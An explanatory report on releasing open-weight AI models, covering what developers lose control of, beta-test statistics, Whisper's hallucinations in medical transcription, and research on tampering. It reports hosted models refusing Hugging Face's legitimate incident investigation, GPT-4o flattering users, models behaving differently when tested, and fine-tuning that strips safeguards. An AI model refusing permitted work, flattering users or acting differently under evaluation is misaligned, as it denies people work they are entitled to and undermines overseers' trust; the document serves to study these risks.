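# Releasing AI systems for free download, and what developers can no longer control afterwards

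## What a developer gives up when an AI system can be downloaded

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are learned during training. A much smaller program combines the weights with whatever a user types in to produce text, pictures or computer code. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help, so the developer has to decide who gets the file.

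A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and people use it over the internet. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 work this way. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone may download. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes seven levels of access. They range from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose developer publishes the weights, training data and code with no restriction on their use.

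Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, change and pass on its code. Meta publishes Llama's weights and the code for running them, but it attaches a restrictive licence and does not publish the training code. The distinction matters less than it may seem for a developer's control, because the weights alone are enough to run the model.

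Agent software is a program that lets a model act for a user, for example by running commands or sending email. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 such products. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls by itself, have permission to change things on a computer, and cope with loosely worded instructions. The program usually sends requests to a model that runs elsewhere, so it contains no weights itself.

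### Following one copy

GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), is easy to follow because most stages of its spread left a public record. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) lists an 8-bit version in its catalogue, dates that version's publication to 16 June 2026, and gives the model's size as 753 billion weights. The version was published on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhipu (2026) released the model under the MIT licence, a short software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell copies as long as the notice stays with them. Zhipu's page also gives the commands for downloading the files and running the model on one's own machine.

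The full GLM-5.2 file takes up about 1.37 terabytes, too much for the graphics chips of most single servers, so people compressed it. One Hugging Face user, Lorbus, in *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, reduced it to about 459 gigabytes through quantization, which stores numbers less precisely. Each compressed weight takes 4 bits instead of 16, and each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight. The smaller file fits on one machine with eight graphics chips. NVIDIA (2026) posted its own compressed version on 25 June, nine days after the date in its catalogue. Another user, harmya-modal, in *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, compressed only some layers and left the rest at 16 bits. That page's family tree for GLM-5.2 lists 141 quantized versions.

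Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. This needs far less computing power than the original training. People can fine-tune a model for legal drafting or for a language the developer neglected, but they can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

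Someone then uploads the result again. One Hugging Face account offers a compressed GLM-5.2 with NVIDIA's description still attached, and a further derivative carries NVIDIA's text under a new name. A reader of either page would have trouble telling who made what. A user may then copy the files to a machine with no internet connection and run them there. The weights send no information back to Zhipu, so it cannot know that this machine exists or which of the many versions is on it.

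### What a host can do

Nearly all of a provider's control over a hosted model comes from the fact that every request passes through the provider's computers. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that a provider can monitor requests sent by outside programs, limit their rate, check who users are and block them at any time. For example, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for its hosted model Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

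A developer that hosts its own model can also withdraw a faulty update. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same for users of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

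The table sets each of a host's controls against what remains of it once other people hold the weights.

| What a host can do | What remains after a download |
|---|---|
| See what people use the model for | Nothing, unless users choose to tell. |
| Cap the amount of use, or filter requests and answers | Nothing enforceable. The developer can supply a filter with the weights, and the user can switch it off. |
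| Check who users are and block an account | Nothing. A licence may forbid a use, but the model runs all the same. |
| Mark output as made by AI | Only the marks that the user leaves in place. |
| Repair a fault for everyone at once | The developer can publish a new version. Each holder installs it or does not. |
| Switch the model off, or go back to an earlier version | The developer can remove its own page. Existing copies keep working. |

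If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, or keeps dangerous material out of its training data, every downloaded copy starts with those protections. But anyone who modifies a copy can weaken them, even without meaning any harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

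Developers don't have perfect control over hosted models either. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Thieves steal the keys that give programs access to hosted models, and a provider that sees every request may still have little idea what a customer does with the answers. But a host has a chance to notice a problem and respond to it, which a developer gives up when a model is downloaded.

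### Weights and agent software lose control differently

A copy of the weights works for as long as there is a machine to run it, without a subscription or a connection to the developer's servers. The main limit is hardware. A distilled model, which is a small model trained to imitate a large one, could run on a personal computer. But Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running DeepSeek's v3 model locally took eight graphics chips costing about $256,000 in total, not including the servers to put them in. Many users of large open-weight models therefore rent machines from a cloud company. This leaves them independent of the model's developer, but the cloud company can still close their accounts.

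The author of downloaded agent software loses control of the code, as with any open-source program, so people can alter it, pass it on and keep using an old version. But if the program calls a hosted model, the model's provider keeps every control in the left-hand column of the table, at least over the requests that reach it. If the provider cuts off the service, the program stays on the user's disk but no longer has a model to call.

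Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of seven of the 30 agents in their index had published the agent framework's code, while nearly all 30 agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They warn that a price rise, an outage or a decline in safety at one provider could affect many products at once. A similar disruption occurred in April 2026, when Anthropic stopped customers from using flat-rate Claude subscriptions to run outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that users could still connect those tools to Claude if they paid by the amount of use, and that some began to look at models they could run themselves.

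An agent program that can work with several models can switch to an open-weight one on the user's own machine, and then neither the program's author nor any model provider can step in. Who could stop a given agent therefore depends on where its model runs, and very little on whether the agent's code is public.

### Why release runs one way

A company can publish the weights of a closed model whenever it likes, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with its two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight releases since GPT-2 in 2019. Once the weights are published, nobody can make the model closed again. In their framework, Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" and treat this as a defining feature of managing their risks. Their view carries some weight because Z.ai, which wrote the framework with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, develops GLM-5.2 and so has a commercial stake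 in open release.

A developer that is unsure whether to release a model has a reason to wait, because a delay is easier to reverse than a release. A company that holds a model back for six months and then decides it was too cautious can still publish it, having lost only the six months, whereas a company that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing has no comparable remedy. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the warning levels in their tests lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since no later safeguard will make up for an error.

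Two things can weaken that reason. Waiting deprives people who would have used the model in the meantime, and if a similar model is already free to download, holding back another may protect nobody. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other available tools. Bengio and colleagues accept the idea but find it hard to apply, and they warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little risk to the last, can add up to a large increase without anyone having to justify the total.

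### What users and the public gain

Most of the benefits of open release have the same causes as the losses. Because the developer cannot see how people use the model, it also cannot see the medical records they enter into it. Hospitals and law firms can run an open-weight model on their own premises, and people without a reliable internet connection can run one too.

Outside researchers gain a great deal when a developer releases a model's weights. Some of the work on how models function internally requires the weights themselves, not just access to a hosted model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the leading edge. When more people examine a model, someone is more likely to find a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. Outsiders cannot repeat the training from the weights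 alone, because they would also need the data and the training code.

Releasing a model's weights increases competition but does not guarantee low prices. A small company can build on a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and any firm with the hardware can sell access to it. Solaiman and colleagues compared prices in early 2025 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output. DeepSeek charged $1.10 for its open-weight v3, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $15 and OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30. But Meta's Llama 3.1, also open-weight, cost $16, slightly more than Claude.

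Downloading a model also protects users from losing access when a government issues an order to its developer. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Willison (2026) logged the end of his access to Fable 5 less than five hours after the order arrived. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide (Bove, 2026), but in the meantime people who had built their work on either model had to find another. Nobody who held a copy of GLM-5.2, which came out four days after the order, could have lost it in this way. Whether this protection is a benefit depends on the order. Anthropic thought this one was mistaken, but said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments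 through a fair legal process. If no government can reach the downloaded copies, it cannot enforce a justified order against them either.

A month later, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion into its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a swarm of AI agents got in through a malicious dataset. To reconstruct what the agents had done, the company's staff wanted AI to read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading hosted models, but the work involved submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside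 the company.

Fortune (2026) later reported, based on the companies' accounts, that the hosted models that had "refused a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. It also reported that the intruder was a combination of OpenAI's own models, at least one of them unreleased. So this attack is not evidence of how criminals use open weights.

This is a single case, and Hugging Face has an interest in the conclusion because its business is sharing models. Still, Anthropic had acknowledged in June that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and passed its complaint on to the providers. The providers could address part of the complaint by loosening the filters for investigators they have vetted. They could not offer the other advantage of running a model locally, which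 was that the credentials never left Hugging Face. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. For a model the size of GLM-5.2, they would also need machines capable of running it.

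## What a small beta test can and cannot show

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to find serious faults beforehand. One common method is a beta test, in which a limited group of users tries the model before general release. Stability AI, for example, gave researchers early access to its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022. If the testers report no failures, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate consistent with that result.

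### The rule of three

Suppose that every session with a system has the same chance p of failing, and that one session's result has no bearing on another's. The chance that a session goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n sessions all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

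(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. After n independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

If 500 beta testers each use a system 20 times and nothing goes wrong, that makes 10,000 clean sessions, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If the released system handles a million sessions a day, that rate would mean 300 failures daily. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out 300. To show there would be fewer than one failure a day, the developer would need more than three million clean sessions. The same 500 testers would each have to run 6,000 sessions, which would take about 20 months at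 ten a day.

A beta test with no failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 sessions has a 37% chance of completing a 10,000-session test without a failure. At a million sessions a day after release, it would fail about 100 times a day.

Small tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that affects one session in a hundred has a 95% chance of turning up within 300 sessions. A developer that hosts its model can look for rarer faults in the first days of use, while one that has published the weights depends on users' reports.

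### Why real beta tests prove less

The rule treats 10,000 sessions as 10,000 independent samples of how people will later use the system. But one person's 20 sessions share the same accent, computer and line of work. If a speech model always fails on a certain accent, a tester's first session shows whether it fails for that person, and the other 19 add no information, so the test amounts to 500 trials. The bound becomes 3/500, which means that up to 0.6% of users could meet the fault every time. If they used the system as much as everyone else, it could fail 6,000 times a day.

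Even that figure holds only if the developer picked the testers at random. People who volunteer for a beta test are often keen on new software and used to working around its faults. If they all speak English, their sessions put no upper limit on how often the system fails in Malay, and recruiting another thousand English speakers does not help. People also find new uses for a system after its release, and some alter the model they download, so the beta results describe a different system from the one they are using.

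Testers can report only the failures they notice. If they notice one in ten, the bound rises tenfold, to 0.3% in the example. They are most likely to miss errors that look like good work, such as a fluent but false sentence in a transcript.

A model may behave differently during a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between the two, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release. A beta test has an advantage here over a laboratory evaluation, because people doing ordinary work give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

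### Estimating failures too rare to see

A record of passes and failures doesn't show how close each pass came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so a model that safely answers a question once might give a harmful answer on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic employees, uses these near misses to estimate how a model would behave over many more queries than a developer can test.

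Their method starts with the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. A developer can estimate this by sending the model the same query many times and counting the bad answers. For most of their experiments, the researchers instead used the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer, which took less computation because the model didn't have to generate any answers.

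They then rank the queries by this probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top one represents the riskiest query in a thousand, and the tenth represents the riskiest in a hundred. The developer wants to know about the riskiest query in, say, 100,000, but the test probably does not include one that bad.

To estimate it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that at the high end these scores should follow a straight line:

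log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor, where p is the original probability for the riskiest query.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 100 million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. But the odds have gone from one in 10^8 to one in 10^4, so the exponent has halved. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 once in ten.

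The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests, some with only 100 queries, 72% did. The average error there was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers.

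In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers generated complete answers and searched them for useful instructions. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of its tries.

A developer may also want to know the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries. This is one minus the product of every query's chance of a good answer. It can be high even when no single query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

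All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users take models into new settings, but they tested neither. They also did not check forecasts more than a thousandfold beyond the test, and a year at a million sessions a day is 36,500 times the size of a 10,000-session beta test. The developer also has to know which behaviour to look for.

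Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use and updating the forecast while the model is in use. Both need records of what users ask, which a developer does not normally get from downloaded copies.

### Whisper in hospitals

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model that anyone can download. It covers 99 languages and usually transcribes speech accurately. But it sometimes adds fluent sentences that nobody spoke, an error researchers call hallucination.

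Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often Whisper hallucinates text. They used 13,140 clips, about ten seconds long on average, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In April and May 2023 the researchers ran the clips twice through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper. Hallucinated text usually changed between runs, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because this method misses any hallucination that was the same both times.

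Of the 312 transcripts with hallucinations, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as invented violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. In one case a speaker described falling ill with a virus, and Whisper added a course of "hyperactivated antibiotics", a medicine that does not exist.

Hallucinations were more common for speakers with aphasia, appearing in 1.7% of their clips compared with 1.2% for the comparison group. These speakers tend to pause for longer, and long pauses made hallucinations more likely. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a sharper difference in longer recordings that they ran through Whisper in October 2023. Of the 56 hallucinations they confirmed, 53 were in recordings of speakers with aphasia, which made up about 70% of all the recordings. They found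 none in five competing services.

Aphasia affects about 0.06% of the population, according to Mei and colleagues. A beta test with 500 randomly chosen people would therefore have a 74% chance of including no one with it, no matter how many sessions each person ran.

Still, a test of 300 clips would miss a fault that occurs in 1.4% of clips only about 1% of the time, if someone compared each transcript with its recording. So the size of the test does not explain how the fault reached hospitals.

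Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported much higher figures in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, an Associated Press investigation. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. A developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These are individual accounts, and Schellmann was also an author of the Koenecke study. But longer recordings could explain part of the gap. A ten-minute recording contains 60 ten-second clips. If each clip had an independent 1.4% chance of a hallucination, more than half of such recordings would contain at least one.

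Burke and Schellmann reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to write up patients' visits. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. Users had downloaded one recent version of Whisper from Hugging Face more than 4.2 million times in one month.

OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but the warning is only advice for a company that downloads the model. In a statement for PBS's *What to know about an AI transcription tool that hallucinates medical interactions*, OpenAI said its usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses, and pointed to a separate model card (a document describing the model) for open-source use.

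Nabla (2024) replied that it had spent three years and $5 million building its own model from Whisper, using 7,000 hours of recorded medical visits. Its software splits each draft note into separate facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and what is known about the patient. The clinician then reviews the note. The automatic check should catch some errors made in summarising the transcript. It is less likely to catch a sentence that the speech model added, because that sentence will also be in the transcript.

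The recording would settle any doubt, but Nabla does not keep it by default, for privacy reasons. Clinicians can store a visit's audio if their employer allows it and the patient consents. Nabla said that over 9 million encounters "hallucination has never been reported as a significant issue". That is hard to interpret because most clinicians can check only against their memory of the visit.

Two days later, Nabla (2024) published a test of its model on the 187 clips on which Whisper had hallucinated, and reported no hallucinations. This is good evidence that the company had dealt with those errors. But even if the 187 clips had been a random sample, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.6% on the model's hallucination rate, which is higher than the 1.4% that Koenecke and colleagues measured for Whisper.

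Whisper had also improved on the same clips. When Koenecke and colleagues ran them through OpenAI's hosted version again in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 still produced hallucinations. They also re-ran 250 random clips, and one produced a hallucination that had not appeared in either earlier run. A model that passes every test built from its old failures can therefore still fail in new places.

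Later research found far higher rates when nobody was speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Whisper large-v3, a later version of the model, produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same version on their own set of such recordings. A hospital therefore cannot expect a published failure rate to hold in a consulting room, where the microphone may pick up long silences and background noise.

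Because Whisper's weights are public, outside researchers could also work on repairs. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity during transcription, which cut the rate they had measured from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% on recordings without speech, with no loss of accuracy. A hospital benefits from either repair only if its software supplier adopts it.

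*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained other speech models, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, and warns that these models can inherit its defects. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites an earlier finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings, so they may not inherit the defects in full.

Medical use has kept growing. By August 2026 Nabla was advertising more than 85,000 clinicians and over 20 million patient encounters a year. That month, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found errors in drug names and diagnoses written by AI scribes. Twenty-seven of these tools, which turn consultations into notes, were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device. The findings concern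 scribes in general, so they do not show how many of the errors came from Whisper.

Open-source software makes it easier for a health service to run its own beta test, with its own staff and patients. *Berta* (2026) describes an open-source scribe that Alberta Health Services, the Canadian province's public health provider, piloted in emergency departments. Four emergency physicians helped design it, and clinicians who used it in routine work gave feedback at weekly meetings. The health service can run the software on computers it controls and swap one speech model for another. Because the pilot tested the scribe on emergency doctors' conversations, a stroke clinic, where more patients have aphasia, would need to run its own test.

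## Testing the versions that others will make

Some people will alter the model they download, so before releasing it, a developer also needs to estimate what a capable person could turn it into.

Many developers of open-weight models instead send dangerous requests to the finished model and report how often it refuses. Refusals are poor evidence of what the model knows. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the safety-trained model scored about zero because it always refused. After OpenAI trained it to comply and gave it more practice in biology, it scored higher than the company's estimate for human experts.

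In a tampering evaluation, the developer alters its own model as an attacker might and then measures what the altered version can do.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI made harmful versions of the larger one. The researchers imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best methods for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. OpenAI kept the harmful versions private and published only an outline of the methods.

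The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities once they had adjusted the training somewhat. They then trained one version for biology, giving it a web browser and specialist questions, and another for hacking. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. To stop it from cheating, they blocked websites that contained solutions.

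The researchers mainly used o3 for comparison, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of capability. At that level, a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For biology, the researchers also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that people could already download. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology, helped to run four more tests, which included only DeepSeek's model out of those three.

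| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | No comparison |
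| Five simulated computer networks | Neither succeeded without hints | No comparison |

Training for hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker might manage that many tries when searching published code for flaws, but would risk being discovered when attacking a live system.

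According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model, without any tampering, already did about as well as gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to release. Wallace and colleagues thought the marginal risk was small but accepted that the release might add something to the biological capabilities already available.

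The study probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because the researchers gave only gpt-oss extra training and tools. However, their training data was fairly small and included no previously undiscovered flaws in real software, and their agent programs were simple. They warned that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI made the decision under its own rules and without external oversight. SecureBio's help with the tests answers only part of this objection, because it gave SecureBio no power to stop the release.

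The results also reflect what OpenAI could achieve in August 2025, but people can keep altering the same weights with newer methods. Tse and colleagues say a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm a model might eventually enable, and want developers to decide in advance what would trigger a new evaluation. Open-weight models have also improved much since gpt-oss failed on the simulated networks. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was reporting that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received them.

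### Weakening safeguards by accident

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early warning that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. It appeared when companies had begun to offer fine-tuning to ordinary customers. Harmless data did less damage than harmful data, but developers could no longer assume that good safety training would survive customisation.

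*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a much larger set of tests, supports this. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score means that the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a widely used model, averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

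The researchers tried many training settings and kept whichever gave the most harmful result, even when the training data was harmless. Ordinary customisation may therefore do less damage than the 0.35 suggests. Even so, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes can't rely on the original developer's safety results and needs to rerun the tests on the version its staff will use.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

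A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals because the knowledge needed to answer is still in the model. A developer could instead keep that knowledge out of the training data, so that an attacker would have to teach it to the model from scratch.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this on models with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter has two stages:

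1. A program searches every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. If it finds at least two, it sets the document aside. This caught about 8% of the documents in the main training set.
2. A small language model, which the researchers had trained partly on documents labelled by experts, reads what the first stage caught. It returns harmless documents to the training data and discards the rest.

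The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the first had flagged. This removed many harmless documents, but the models showed no decline on tests of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Each step adjusts the weights slightly in response to a batch of examples. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

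O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a high barrier. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the training text to be harder to get. The material they used came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and test questions, which were only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. Nobody has established how much text an attacker would need.

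The filter offered little protection when the missing knowledge was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers. When they supplied the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well. An agent with a search tool could give a model similar help. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made the models much worse at using the summaries. But no model resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

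O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a search tool can find the information, because a person can then find it without the model. This is a good answer when the text is easy to follow, but it is less convincing when the reader needs the model to explain the text or combine it with other sources.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut this way. Casper and colleagues conclude that the result may depend on how a developer filters the data, but say precise comparisons are difficult because developers publish so little about what they removed. Research so far suggests that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a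 narrow topic. Filtering does not reliably prevent toxic language, which requires no specialist knowledge.

More precise filtering may help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

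The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. But GLM-5.2 has more than 400 times as many weights as the largest model that Rathi and Radford trained, so the trend would have to hold far beyond the sizes they tested. Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate users need. A hospital, for example, would have little use for a model that knows no medicine. Casper and colleagues leave open whether developers can separate the skills for attacking computer systems from those for defending them.

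### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that has already trained its model can apply filtering only by training the model again. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that they can add to a finished model and that fine-tuning cannot easily remove. The best known is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024).

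TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for a few steps, and measures how well the attack worked. It then adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would work less well, and repeats the process with other attacks. Throughout, it tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

λ₁ × L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

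Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L₁ is high when the attack succeeds, and L₂ is high when the model loses its ordinary abilities. The developer balances the two by choosing λ₁ and λ₂. Without the second term, the program could make the model safe by removing its ordinary abilities.

The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded the model for increasing the attacker's errors, it learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. They got better results by rewarding the model for remaining uncertain after the attack. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

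Other researchers could not confirm this level of protection. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR because two independent groups had found that it protected poorly against fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues tested the version that TAR's developers had published. In their most harmful test, it scored 0.12 below the unprotected model's 0.88. But before any tampering, it scored only about 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Some of that loss came from failing to answer in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers.

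Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while leaving the model useful. TAR lowered the average score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Each of the 21 models in the main experiment scored above 0.74 after at least one attack while keeping at least 90% of its performance on the general knowledge test. Most of the attacks were on models with no more than 8 billion weights, but early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion gave similar results.

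Part of the disagreement comes from how hard each group tried to break the defences. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 training settings for each attack on each of the 21 models, so a defence couldn't pass just because the tester had chosen poor settings. They also rejected attacks that damaged the model too much. In one experiment without that limit, a model's general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. That model would have looked very dangerous on the harmfulness test, but it might have been too damaged to help anyone do harm.

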